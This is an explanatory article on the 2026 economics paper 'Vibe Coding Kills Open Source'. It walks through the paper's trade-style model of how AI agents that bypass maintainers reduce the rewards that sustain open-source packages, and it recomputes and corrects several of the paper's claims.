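# The economic model of open-source sustainability in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" (2026)

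## What open-source maintainers gain from their users, and what the paper asks

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economics paper by Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann, examines what happens to open-source software when people leave the handling of it to AI agents. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share, usually without payment. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In the paper's mathematical model, AI makes existing code easier to use but also removes much of the contact with users from which the code's developers benefit. In the model's main case, the loss of contact outweighs this benefit, and developers start and share fewer projects.

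### Packages and the people who keep them working

Programmers rarely write a program from scratch. Someone who needs a web page to show a calendar, or an app to fetch data from another computer, will usually use code that a stranger has already written. Such a reusable piece of software is called a package. Programmers get packages from registries, which are public catalogues that store each package under a fixed name. For example, npm is a registry for JavaScript, the language used on most web pages. A programmer can download a package by typing one command with its name.

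Copying one package usually means copying others, because packages include other packages. Suppose a programmer picks 20 packages, each of those includes ten more, and each of those includes another ten. If none overlap, the program now depends on 2,220 packages. The Financial Times app depends on more than 2,000, as Sam Learner reported in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage* (2026), an article for the newspaper's magazine.

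All this code needs a maintainer to keep adjusting it, because devices, browsers and other packages change and people discover security holes. Code that nobody adjusts eventually stops working. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish developer, maintains cURL, a tool for moving data between machines that first appeared in 1996. The project's maintainers put the number of installations of its core component above 20 billion. More than 3,000 people have contributed to cURL, yet Stenberg told Learner that for a long time nobody else had worked on it full time. He still has funding and a large pool of volunteers, while many maintainers have neither. For simplicity, Koren and his co-authors assume that each project has one developer, who builds it and then decides whether to share it.

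### What users bring a maintainer

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why programmers would give their work away, and much of their answer lies in rewards that come later. A programmer whose work outsiders can inspect may get a better job, a stake in a company or easier access to investors, and may also enjoy the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole treated both the career benefits and the respect as returns on signaling, because good public code is evidence of talent. They argued that programmers have a stronger incentive to signal when their work is more visible to the people whose opinion matters to them.

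Maintainers also earn money by finding consulting clients among their users, selling paid add-ons, running hosted versions for a fee, or taking donations. All of these returns, including reputation, can begin with the same small event, as an invented example shows.

Suppose Ana maintains a free package that draws calendars on web pages. Ben is building a booking page for a clinic and visits the project's website to learn how the package works. He notices that the calendar mishandles leap years and reports the error. Ana fixes it in public within a day, and a year later Ben's employer, who has heard about the fix, offers her a job. The clinic also wants the calendar to read its old patient records, and the website mentions that Ana takes commissions, so Ben hires her for a week. The site also advertises a paid add-on for recurring appointments and a version that Ana runs on her own servers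 for a monthly fee. Ben buys the add-on and gives five dollars through the donation button next to the code.

Ben could instead ask an AI agent for a booking page. The agent picks Ana's package, installs it and connects it to the rest of the program. This gives the clinic its calendar and adds one to Ana's download count.

Engagement is users' direct contact with a project, such as reading its documentation, reporting bugs and asking public questions. People could always install a package without visiting the project's website, but they generally had to read about an unfamiliar package before they could get anything done with it, so use usually came with engagement.

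Real cases resemble Ana's. Months before interviewing at the Financial Times, Learner released a free tool that traces the downstream paths of rivers, and credits the job to the tool's success. The makers of Tailwind CSS, a popular package for styling web pages, sold premium products to visitors to their website, and Koren cites the site's falling traffic as a warning. These anecdotes are weak evidence of how much the average maintainer receives.

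How well the story fits depends on the maintainer. Koren said on the podcast Practical AI that whatever developers care about, including money, fame and the satisfaction of solving other people's problems, is roughly proportional to the human attention they get. That seems about right for a hobbyist or a consultant. It is less obvious for someone like Rich Harris, the creator of the web framework Svelte, whom the cloud company Vercel has employed since 2021, because a salary doesn't fall each time a user fails to visit. Koren's reply is that corporate developers are also happier when more people use their product. This is plausible, but it links reward to users more loosely than in Ana's case. The paper combines all these rewards into a single average, the reward per user.

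### Why code can be worth far more than its makers receive

Code is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Ana writes the calendar package once, and the ten-thousandth clinic to install it adds no expense or work for her, except perhaps another question to answer. The total benefit therefore grows with the number of users, while the work of writing the package stays the same. Because the package is free, Ana receives only the part of that benefit that comes back to her through a job, a commission, a sale or a gift.

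In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of the most widely used open-source packages in two ways. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the "supply-side" value is $4.15 billion, the cost of writing all the packages again once. The "demand-side" value is $8.8 trillion, the cost if every firm that uses them had to write its own replacements. Firms would then spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

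Dividing the larger figure by the smaller gives a ratio of about 2,100, but this is only a rough estimate. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger figure. The foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, also sponsored the Harvard research. In *questioning the value of open source software*, Whitacre (2024) called the study fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts.

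There is good reason to doubt the study's $8.8 trillion estimate, which adds up what firms would spend if each rebuilt the free packages alone. If those packages vanished, some company would write a calendar, for example, and sell it to thousands of clinics for a small fraction of that total. Even after a 99 percent cut, though, the estimate would still be about twenty times the $4.15 billion cost of writing the code. For the economics of maintenance, it matters more that the $4.15 billion is a production cost and not anyone's income. The study therefore shows that open source is worth far more than it costs to write, but it doesn't measure what maintainers earn.

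Koren said on Practical AI that a company selling proprietary software can do well with a handful of rich clients, but an open-source project keeps so little of the value it creates that it needs an enormous number of users. Anything that reduces that share further will therefore hurt the project more than it would hurt the company.

### Vibe coding, and the question

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post to describe programming in which one accepts whatever the AI writes and can "forget that the code even exists" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

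Koren and colleagues use "vibe coding" differently from Karpathy. In their paper, it means building software through an AI agent that selects and assembles packages for the user, who often reads no documentation, reports no bugs and has no other dealings with maintainers. The definition depends on who chooses and handles the packages, so an engineer who checks every line an agent writes is still vibe coding if the agent chooses the calendar and the engineer never opens Ana's website. Using a package this way is AI-mediated use, while dealing with the project oneself, as in Ben's first approach, is direct use.

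Koren traces the paper to November or December 2025, when his social media feeds were full of people showing off apps they had vibe coded and inviting others to download them. He wondered why he should download one when he could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make the same app in half an hour to fit his own needs. He realized that people could now write software for one person or a few. The model still reflects that idea, since its typical final user assembles a one-off solution, such as a script or an internal tool, from existing packages.

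He and his co-authors had already been studying the software industry for some time. Koren and Békés work at Central European University in Vienna, and Hinz and Lohmann work at Bielefeld University and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy in Germany. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, issued it as CEPR Discussion Paper 21145.

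"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" examines how AI-mediated use affects the supply of open-source software, and the people who rely on it, once developers and users have adjusted. AI-mediated use affects the supply through two opposing channels.

The first channel is easier use. An agent can use a package without the user spending hours reading, so every existing package becomes more useful. Developers benefit too, because they build new packages out of old ones, and if building gets easier, more of them should try it. The second channel is lost engagement. A user who works through an agent doesn't visit, so Ana's package may spread while she gets less out of it. Developers who foresee this have less reason to start a project or share one. Both channels strengthen as more users turn to agents, so the net effect is hard to predict by intuition.

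Koren doesn't think surveys would settle it either. He argued on Practical AI that even a survey of hundreds of thousands of programmers doesn't necessarily capture the whole system of developers and users and how they respond to one another. There was also very little data when the team began. A model at least has to account for those responses consistently, so when users give attention to an agent, less is left for maintainers. But its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about what developers want and how users choose.

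The title has no caveat, but the claim in the abstract is narrower. Koren and colleagues derive the decline for the case in which maintainers earn only through direct engagement, and they conclude that keeping open source at its current scale would take major changes in how maintainers get paid. Koren admits that the title drew "a little bit of heat", and defends it by saying that a title isn't clickbait if it is true.

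### A model from the economics of trade

All four authors began as specialists in international trade, and they took their model from that field. In Paul Krugman's *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (1980), every firm makes its own variety of a product and must cover a fixed cost, while customers like to have many varieties. Firms keep entering the market until profits are gone. Marc Melitz's *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (2003) lets the firms differ. Each pays to enter, only then learns how productive it is, and stays in business if its sales will cover its costs. The model applies to open source with little change if developers replace firms and quality replaces productivity. Ana spends months on a package, finds out how good it is, and releases it only if the users it is likely to attract will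 make the work of documenting and maintaining it worthwhile. Koren told Learner that the team had started from standard trade models, in which firms with products of different quality compete, and realised that the analogy with open source was not bad. He said there may be little money in it, but "every developer wants their package to be popular".

Unlike a manufacturer, who sets a price and earns a margin on each sale, Ana gives her package away, and in the model she has no control over the reward per user. If that reward falls because her users now work through agents, she cannot charge the remaining users more to make up the difference. She can only decide whether to build a package and whether to share it.

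## The model before AI: who starts a project and who shares it

Koren and colleagues first model a baseline case without AI agents. In this case, how many developers build a package like Ana's and how many share one depend on only a few quantities.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are one million users and a maintainer gains one dollar from each, in money or in reputation worth that much. Building a package takes 1,000 dollars' worth of work, and sharing it takes another 5,000. The paper sets the number of users to one, which changes only the scale. The parameter values below are those Koren and colleagues prefer, taken mostly from GitHub data and studies of other software markets. The results for the example follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in the paper.

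### Building a package before knowing how good it is

A developer first pays the development cost, $\Phi$, to design, build and test a package, and only then learns its quality, $q$. Koren and colleagues keep this order from Melitz's trade model because software quality is hard to predict.

They assume that quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which most draws lie near the minimum and a few lie far above it. The minimum quality is 1, and the chance that a project turns out better than some level $x$ is

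$$\Pr(q > x) = x^{-\gamma}.$$

The shape parameter $\gamma$ determines how quickly high quality becomes rare. At the preferred value of 3, one project in eight has quality above 2 and one in a thousand has quality above 10. A lower $\gamma$ would give the distribution a fatter tail, meaning that excellent projects would be more common.

Nobody observes quality directly, so the support for this assumption comes from popularity. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, holds about 125 million repositories, or project folders. Only 10.32 million of them have ever received a star, which users give to projects they like, and a small number of those have most of the stars.

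### How users choose

Each user picks one package, which is a simplification because real programs include hundreds. The value of a package to a user is the product of its quality, a multiplier $u$ that is the same for every package, and a random term for how well the package fits that user's needs. Before AI, $u$ is constant. Because of the random term, users do not all choose the highest-quality package. For example, an elaborate calendar may suit a hospital but not Ben's clinic.

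Averaged over all these needs, the chance that a user picks a given package is proportional to $q^{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ measures how substitutable packages are. At the preferred value of about 1.5, a package that is twice as good attracts 2.8 times as many users. Quality matters more when users find packages more interchangeable. At $\sigma = 3$, the better package would attract eight times as many users.

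The fraction of all users who choose a package of quality $q$ is therefore

$$n(q) = \frac{q^{\sigma}}{m_s\,\bar q^{\,\sigma}}.$$

Here $m_s$ is variety, the number of shared packages, and $\bar q$ is their average quality, with better packages counting for more. The maintainer's total reward is the reward per user, $\pi$, times the number of users.

In the model, the number of users is fixed and everyone uses some package. If Ana releases a calendar, all its users would otherwise have chosen another package. A better selection of packages cannot bring in new users, which limits what additional projects can achieve.

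### Who shares

Once a developer knows the quality of the finished package, the development cost no longer affects the decision, because the money or time is already gone. The developer compares the expected reward with the sharing cost, $\tau$, which covers packaging, documentation and later maintenance. Better packages have more users, so there is a cutoff quality, $q_0$, above which developers share and below which they keep the project to themselves. At the cutoff the reward exactly equals the sharing cost:

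$$\pi\, n(q_0) = \tau.$$

In the example, the weakest shared package has 5,000 users, who bring in the 5,000 dollars that sharing costs.

The Pareto assumption makes the rest easy to solve. If one removes everything below some level from a Pareto distribution, what remains has the same shape and simply starts higher up. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026), a paper on the statistics of trade, relies on the same property: in a Melitz model, the cutoff changes how many firms sell in a market and the scale of their sales, but not how fat the tail is. It follows that the average stays at a fixed multiple of the cutoff, a relation that also appears in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024), where the quantity is firms' technology. For packages,

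$$\bar q = \Lambda q_0, \qquad \Lambda = \left(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-\sigma}\right)^{1/\sigma}.$$

This requires $\gamma$ to be greater than $\sigma$, since otherwise a few enormous successes would make the average infinite. At the preferred values, $\Lambda$ is about 1.59 and $\Lambda^{\sigma}$ is exactly 2, so the average shared package has twice as many users as the weakest one. The most popular 1 percent of shared packages have 10 percent of the users. Real use may well be more concentrated. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, a news report on the Harvard estimate of open source's value, about 3,000 developers account for about 95 percent of that value.

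Variety now follows by division. The weakest shared package earns $\tau$, so the average one earns $\tau\Lambda^{\sigma}$. All of them together earn $\pi$, because each user rewards exactly one maintainer. The number of shared packages is the total reward divided by the average reward:

$$m_s = \frac{\pi}{\tau \Lambda^{\sigma}}.$$

In the example, the users bring in a million dollars and the average package earns 10,000, so there is room for 100 packages.

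### Why more projects do not mean more packages

The formula for variety contains neither the development cost nor entry, $m$, the number of projects that developers start. Entry affects the cutoff instead:

$$q_0 = \left(\frac{\tau\, m\, \Lambda^{\sigma}}{\pi}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Suppose entry in the example doubles from 500 projects to 1,000. If the cutoff stayed the same, developers would share twice as many packages, each with half as many users. The weakest packages would then earn 2,500 dollars each, less than the 5,000 dollars it costs to share one. Their developers would keep them private, and the cutoff would rise from 1.71 to 2.15, leaving 100 shared packages, the same number as before entry doubled. Average quality would be 26 percent higher.

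Koren and colleagues note that the Pareto tail makes the two forces cancel exactly. If very good projects were rarer than a Pareto distribution implies, the average shared package would exceed a high cutoff by less, so additional entry would increase variety somewhat. Variety would also grow if better packages drew new users into the market. The exact cancellation therefore depends on convenient assumptions. More generally, when projects compete for limited attention, the number worth maintaining grows less than proportionally with the number started.

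In the model, therefore, a change that only lowers the cost of writing code cannot increase the stock of shared packages.

### How many developers start

Developers keep starting projects as long as the expected reward, after the sharing cost, is greater than the development cost. This is the free-entry condition that the model shares with its relatives in trade. In equilibrium, when nobody gains by changing course, expected profit is zero. Costs then use up the entire reward $\pi$. At the preferred values half of it goes on sharing and the other half on development. The paper's expression for entry includes $\Lambda$, but it simplifies to

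$$m = \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\pi}{\Phi}.$$

In the example, half a million dollars is left for development and each project costs 1,000 dollars to develop, so developers start 500 projects and share 100 of them.

The 500 developers who start a project break even on average, but most of them lose money. Four hundred spend 1,000 dollars each and share nothing. Another 31 or so share a package that earns more than it cost to share, but not enough to also cover the cost of building it. About 431 of the 500 would have been better off not starting, and the high earnings of the other 69 or so offset their losses.

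The simplified formula also contradicts the paper's remark that a fatter tail makes entry less attractive because the best projects then take more of the market. A fatter tail means a lower $\gamma$, which raises $m$ at any given development cost. Developers then share fewer packages, so sharing costs take up less of the total reward and more is left to pay for attempts.

The formulas hold only if the cutoff is at least 1, the minimum quality. At the preferred values, developers share a fraction $\Phi/\tau$ of projects (one in five in the example), so sharing must cost at least as much as development. If it cost less, every developer would share and the formulas would no longer apply. Koren and colleagues include the lower limit on quality in their definition of equilibrium, but they do not check it when they prove that an equilibrium exists.

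For real software the condition is probably easy to meet. The paper counts 13.4 million JavaScript repositories, of which 840,419, or about one in 16, appear as packages on npm. Taken literally, that share would mean that sharing costs 16 times as much as development. Such a high ratio is more plausible because $\tau$ includes all later maintenance. Many repositories are also exercises or private experiments that nobody meant to publish, so the true cost ratio is presumably lower.

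### Software as an ingredient of software

So far the development cost has been a fixed number. But since packages include other packages, a richer shared stock makes new ones cheaper to build. Koren and colleagues call this feedback "software-begets-software", and they represent it with

$$\Phi = \kappa^{1-\beta}\,\mathcal{U}^{-\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{U} = \bar q\, u\, m_s^{1/\sigma}.$$

Developers make new software from labor and existing software, where $\kappa$ is the cost of labor and $\beta$ is the share of existing software in production. User utility, $\mathcal{U}$, measures what users get from the whole stock of packages. It rises in proportion to average quality, and it also rises with variety because users with more packages to choose from are more likely to find one that fits. At the preferred values, doubling variety at the same average quality raises user utility by 59 percent.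 Koren and colleagues assume that developers benefit from the stock in the same way as other users.

With $\beta$ at its preferred value of 1/3, a 1 percent rise in user utility lowers the development cost by a third of a percent. If entry rises by 1 percent, average quality rises by a third of a percent and the development cost falls by a ninth of a percent. The lower cost raises entry by another ninth of a percent, which raises quality again, and so on. Each round is a ninth the size of the last, so entry rises by 1.125 percent in total. In general, this feedback multiplies an initial change in entry by $1/\eta$, where $\eta = 1 - \beta/\gamma$.

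Koren and colleagues describe the feedback as a force that once accelerated the growth of open source and can now accelerate its decline. At their preferred values, it adds a modest extra eighth to a change in entry in either direction, so most of the change comes from the original cause.

### What a 1 percent change does

If the reward per user falls by 1 percent, there is 1 percent less to pay for projects, so entry and variety both fall by 1 percent. The loss of variety lowers user utility by two thirds of a percent, which raises the development cost by about 0.22 percent. The higher cost reduces entry further, and repeated feedback brings this additional loss to 0.25 percent, so entry falls by 1.25 percent in total.

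A percentage change in the reward moves entry about 3.3 times as much as the same percentage change in $u$, because the reward has to cover the whole cost of a project, while more useful packages lower only the part that depends on existing software. If every package becomes 1 percent more useful, the development cost falls by a third of a percent. This raises entry by a third of a percent directly and by 0.375 percent once the feedback is included.

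The table shows these effects next to those of the two remaining costs. The numbers are calculated from Koren and colleagues' formulas at $\beta = 1/3$, $\gamma = 3$ and $\sigma = 1.5$.

| Effect of a 1 percent rise in | Entry | Variety | Average quality | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per user, $\pi$ | +1.25% | +1% | +0.08% | +0.75% |
| Usefulness of packages, $u$ | +0.375% | 0 | +0.125% | +1.125% |
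| Labor cost, $\kappa$ | −0.75% | 0 | −0.25% | −0.25% |
| Sharing cost, $\tau$ | −0.125% | −1% | +0.29% | −0.375% |

Developers' decisions to start projects respond far more to reward than to usefulness, but users gain more from a 1 percent rise in $u$ than from a 1 percent rise in $\pi$, because they enjoy the added usefulness directly. A change that lowers entry therefore need not harm users if it also makes packages useful enough to compensate.

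The last row contradicts the paper's text. Koren and colleagues write that entry rises with the sharing cost because $\gamma$ is greater than $\sigma$, so the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety. But the effect in their equation (9) is negative under exactly that condition. When sharing becomes 1 percent more expensive, variety falls by 1 percent, which lowers user utility by 0.67 percent. The higher cutoff raises quality, but this recovers only about half of that loss. The stock of packages becomes less useful to developers, so building becomes more expensive and entry falls by 0.125 percent.

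Without the feedback, the sharing cost would have no effect on entry. When the cost rises, developers share proportionally fewer packages, so their total spending on sharing stays the same.

Koren and colleagues also conclude, incorrectly, that any change that raises entry raises average quality. A lower sharing cost raises entry slightly but reduces average quality, because weaker packages become worth sharing. These corrections don't affect their theorems about AI, which hold the sharing cost constant, but they matter for predicting what cheaper upkeep would do.

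### Whether there are enough projects

Koren and colleagues then compare the equilibrium with the choice of a social planner, an imagined authority that maximizes user utility minus total development cost. In their Theorem 1, developers start fewer projects than the planner would if the reward per user is less than $\bar q u$, the average quality of packages times their usefulness.

This is not obvious, because new projects can also be wasteful. Mankiw and Whinston identified two opposing effects in *Free entry and social inefficiency* (1986). A firm that enters a market gains from the customers it takes from rivals, but society gains nothing when a customer just switches. This "business stealing" leads to too many firms. In one of their examples, in which all firms sell the same product, seven enter where three would be best. But a firm with a distinctive product also gives customers a benefit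 for which it isn't fully paid, and this leads to too few firms.

Melitz and Redding (2012) explain in *Heterogeneous Firms and Trade* that the market produces the efficient number of firms in Melitz's single-sector model. That result depends on every firm charging the same percentage markup over cost. In the open-source model, maintainers charge no price and their reward isn't tied to what users gain, so there could be too many packages or too few. Business stealing pushes toward too many, and it is as strong as it can be because every user of a new package would otherwise have used another one. But users keep nearly all the benefit of better software, which pushes toward too few.

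The published proof is only a sketch. Koren and colleagues show how user utility and total development cost grow with entry, and then argue in words that developers who receive less than the full social value will start too little. The missing step is short. At the preferred values, 1 percent more entry raises user utility by 0.33 percent. It raises total development cost by 0.89 percent, slightly less than 1 because each project becomes cheaper to build. In equilibrium the total development cost is half of $\pi$. The planner therefore wants more projects than the market supplies when

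$$\mathcal{U} > \eta\,\sigma\,\pi,$$

which at the preferred values means that users must get at least 1.33 times what maintainers do.

The theorem states a slightly different condition, which leaves out variety and the factor $\eta\sigma$, so the two conditions can give different results. If variety were 1 on the model's scale and $\bar q u$ were 10 percent above $\pi$, the theorem's condition would hold, but the planner would want fewer projects.

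Such a case is far from the paper's estimate of what open source is worth. Koren and colleagues put development costs at about 0.1 percent of user utility, and the Harvard figures quoted by Willison would give about half that. Since development costs are half of the total reward, the paper's ratio implies that user utility is about 500 times the reward. In the model, 1.33 times would be enough for developers to start too few projects. That conclusion would hold even if user utility were 99 percent smaller, because it would still be five times the reward.

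The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the size of the benefit. Taken literally, the same equations imply that the planner would want about 43,000 times as many projects, but only about 11 times as many if the benefit is cut by 99 percent. The result is too sensitive to serve as a policy target, and the paper doesn't propose one.

Koren and colleagues add that the theorem is equivalent to saying that too few packages are shared, but this conflicts with their own formula for variety. Their planner chooses only how many projects developers start, and developers still decide whether to share them. Starting more projects would raise the cutoff and improve the average package, but the number of packages would stay the same. In this comparison, developers in the market start too few projects, so average quality is too low.

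The distinction affects the two remedies that Koren and colleagues mention. They treat GitHub Sponsors, a service through which people donate to maintainers, as raising the reward per user, which in the model increases both entry and variety. They treat grants from foundations as lowering the development cost. Such a grant leads to more attempts and better packages, but it increases the number of shared packages only if it also pays for some of the work of sharing and maintaining them.

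## What the model predicts when users work through AI

In the baseline model, a user picks a package and can only use it directly. Koren and colleagues introduce AI by adding a second choice, in which the user decides whether to work with the chosen package directly or through an AI agent. The model represents easier use as a higher multiplier, $u$, and lost engagement as a lower reward per user, $\pi$.

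This section uses the same invented example as the baseline, with one million users worth a dollar each, 500 projects, and 100 shared packages. Unless attributed to the paper, the figures below are calculated from its equations and do not appear in it.

### Direct use or an agent

Suppose Ben has chosen Ana's calendar, a package of quality $q$. Using it directly is worth $q$ on average, and using it through AI is worth $\zeta q$ on average, so $\zeta$ (zeta) is the relative productivity of working through AI. A value of 0 means there is no AI, 1 means the two modes are equally good on average, and 2 means an agent gets twice as much out of the same package. The model also multiplies the value of each mode by a random term, since users' circumstances differ. An engineer with an unusual security requirement may do better with the documentation than with any agent, and someone who can't program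 may get nothing from the documentation.

The random terms have the same kind of distribution as those in the choice among packages, so the same rule applies. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to its value raised to a power. For packages the power was $\sigma$. For the two modes it is $\theta$, which measures how readily users switch between direct and AI-mediated use of the same package. Quality is the same in both modes and cancels. Direct use then has a weight of 1 and AI-mediated use a weight of $\zeta^{\theta}$, so the vibe-coding share, the fraction of users who work through an agent, is

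$$v = \frac{\zeta^{\theta}}{1+\zeta^{\theta}}.$$

With $\theta = 3$, one user in nine chooses an agent half as productive as direct use, half choose an equally productive one, and eight in nine choose one twice as productive. The share plotted against $\zeta$ is an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first because a poor agent suits few people, steeply in the middle because many users are close to indifferent, and slowly again at the top because the remaining direct users have strong reasons to stay. A higher $\theta$ puts more users near indifference and makes the middle steeper.

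Koren and colleagues draw this curve for $\theta = 3.5$ and write that small improvements in AI can set off rapid shifts in use, but the curve is not that steep at this value. A 10 percent improvement starting from $\zeta = 1$ raises the share from 50 to 58 percent. Raising it from 10 to 90 percent takes a 3.5-fold increase in $\zeta$, which is not a small improvement, though AI may well have improved that much.

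Because quality cancels out, agents take the same fraction of direct users from every package, famous or obscure. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" acknowledges that real packages differ in their exposure, since some are infrastructure that few people look at. The order of choices in the model is also a little odd, because the user selects a package and only then turns to an agent, while the paper defines vibe coding as the agent selecting the packages. An agent in the model therefore picks exactly what its user would have picked. If real agents favor packages that are already well known, use will become more concentrated than the model allows.

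### What the extra option is worth

A user who can choose between the modes gets the better of the two. Averaged over the random terms, this is worth $q(1+\zeta^{\theta})^{1/\theta}$. Since $1-v$ equals $1/(1+\zeta^{\theta})$, the multiplier can be written in terms of the share alone:

$$u = (1+\zeta^{\theta})^{1/\theta} = (1-v)^{-1/\theta}.$$

Without AI, $u$ is 1. With $\theta = 3$ and an agent that is no better than direct use on average, $u$ is 1.26, because each user can pick whichever of the two suits the task. When 70 percent of users work through AI, $u$ is 1.49.

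The formula can be used to infer the gain from AI without measuring productivity, but only if $\theta$ is known. If the AI-mediated share is 70 percent and $\theta = 3$, AI-mediated use is 1.33 times as productive as direct use. With the same share and $\theta = 1.2$, it is about twice as productive, and $u$ is 2.73. When $\theta$ is low, the two modes are poor substitutes and people give up direct use only for a much better agent, so the same amount of switching implies a larger gain. Koren and colleagues call it crucial to distinguish these cases.

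### When only developers use AI

Theorem 2 covers the "short run," in which developers build their packages with AI but users still use them directly. Maintainers therefore keep the full reward of one dollar per user.

At a share of 70 percent and $\theta = 3$, existing packages become 1.49 times as useful to developers. Because existing software has only a one-third share in the production of new software, this lowers development costs by about 12 percent. Feedback between existing and new software brings the total saving to 14 percent. In the example, a project costs 860 dollars to build, and entry rises by 16 percent, from 500 projects to 581.

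Variety does not change, because it depends only on the reward and the sharing cost. The 581 projects compete for the same 100 places, so the quality cutoff rises from 1.71 to 1.80 and average quality rises by 5 percent. User utility also rises by 5 percent, because users get better packages but not the convenience of an agent. Developers release 17 percent of their projects instead of 20 percent, and keep 481 to themselves instead of 400.

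Koren and colleagues connect these unshared projects with "AI slop", a term for worthless AI output. As an example, they cite Stenberg's estimate that 20 percent of the security reports cURL received in 2025 were slop. The connection is loose, because an unshared project in the model bothers nobody, while a false security report can take up a volunteer's evening.

Theorem 2 is also hard to match to a real situation. The final user in the model is often a programmer like Ben, so the theorem applies only if programmers who write packages use AI and programmers who only use packages do not. In practice, these are often the same people with the same tools. The model also assumes that only final users bring maintainers a reward, so maintainers lose nothing when developers stop visiting the projects they build on. The theorem is therefore more useful for isolating the effect of cheaper development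 than for forecasting.

Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, studies much the same effect in isolation. Builders of digital products compete for a fixed pool of attention and earn a fixed amount per unit. Leaving aside people who stick with what they already use, the number of builders equals total earnings divided by the cost of building one product. Halving that cost doubles the number of builders and halves the attention each one gets. In this model, AI changes only the cost of building, not the earnings per unit of attention.

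### When users work through AI too

Theorem 3, the authors' long-run case, removes that protection. Users now work through agents as well, and maintainers earn only from those who still come directly:

$$\pi = \bar\pi\,(1-v),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the reward per user before AI. At a share of 70 percent, Ana's average reward falls from a dollar to 30 cents. AI-mediated users who contributed something would soften the loss, but here they contribute nothing.

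Koren and colleagues describe the outcome as a horse race between cheaper development and lost reward. At their preferred values, the lost reward has a much larger effect. Entry is proportional to the reward divided by the development cost, so if the reward falls by 70 percent, the development cost must also fall by 70 percent to keep entry unchanged. Easier use of existing packages lowers that cost by only about 12 percent. With the feedback included, a 1 percent fall in the number of direct users reduces entry by 1.25 percent through the lost reward and raises it by 0.125 percent through easier use. When 70 percent of users work through AI, the lost reward alone would cut entry to 22 percent of its old level, and easier use raises that to 26 percent.

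The theorem expresses each result as a power of $1-v$. With $d = 1/\sigma - 1/\theta$, the results simplify to

$$\frac{m}{m_0} = (1-v)^{1+\beta d/\eta}, \qquad \frac{m_s}{m_{s,0}} = 1-v,$$

$$\frac{\mathcal U}{\mathcal U_0} = (1-v)^{d/\eta}, \qquad \frac{\bar q}{\bar q_0} = (1-v)^{\beta d/(\gamma-\beta)}.$$

The subscript 0 marks values before AI. At the preferred values with $\theta = 3$, the exponents are 1.125 for entry, 1 for variety, 0.042 for average quality and 0.375 for user utility. The table applies these exponents to four vibe-coding shares, and its last four columns give each quantity as a multiple of its level before AI.

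| Share using AI, $v$ | Relative productivity, $\zeta$ | Multiplier, $u$ | Entry | Variety | Average quality | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 2.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

In the model, AI use reduces the number of shared packages much more than their average quality. When nine in ten users work through AI, the average shared package is only 9 percent worse, but there are 90 percent fewer packages.

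At a share of 70 percent, developers in the example start 129 projects and share 30. Each project now costs 1,162 dollars to build, up from 1,000 dollars before AI. The cost rises because developers have far fewer packages to build on, which outweighs the benefit of agents making each package easier to build on.

The remaining maintainers earn as much as before. Thirty packages share a million users, so the average package has about 33,000 users instead of 10,000. Thirty percent of those users, or 10,000, still come directly, so the average maintainer still earns 10,000 dollars. Developers stop starting projects until the remaining ones can cover their costs again. Someone who then looked only at surviving packages would see more users per package and no drop in engagement, but would miss the loss, which is the packages that developers never released.

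Users become worse off as AI improves, even though nobody forces them to use it. Each user chooses an agent because it is better for them, and one person's visit to a project's website has almost no effect on how many packages exist. But when a million users make the same choice, developers lose most of their reward, and no user takes into account the harm they cause by no longer visiting. Koren and colleagues attribute the fall in utility to business stealing. That can't be right, because business stealing leads to too many projects, and here users suffer from having too few.

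The bottom of the table also depends on the assumption that everyone must use some shared package. At a share of 99 percent, AI-mediated use is 4.6 times as productive as direct use, yet user utility is 18 percent of what it was. An agent that capable might write a calendar itself instead of using a shared package, but the model does not allow this.

### Which results need the modes to be close substitutes

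Theorem 3 assumes that $\theta$ is greater than $\sigma$, meaning that users switch more readily between the two modes than between packages, though some of its conclusions hold without this assumption.

Variety falls whatever $\theta$ is, because it is proportional to the reward. Entry falls for any $\theta$ above 1 at the preferred values, and in fact for every combination of values that the model permits. Its exponent has the same sign as

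$$\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\theta}\right)+\beta\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

The first term is positive because $\beta < 1$ and $\theta > 1$, and the second is positive because $\gamma > \sigma$. The fall in entry is therefore the more robust result, provided that maintainers earn only from direct users and AI doesn't reduce the labor needed to write new code.

Average quality and user utility fall only if $\theta$ exceeds $\sigma$. Easier use raises utility by a factor of $(1-v)^{-1/\theta}$, while the loss of variety lowers it by a factor of $(1-v)^{1/\sigma}$. If $\theta$ is smaller than $\sigma$, the gain outweighs the loss, building becomes cheaper, and average quality rises.

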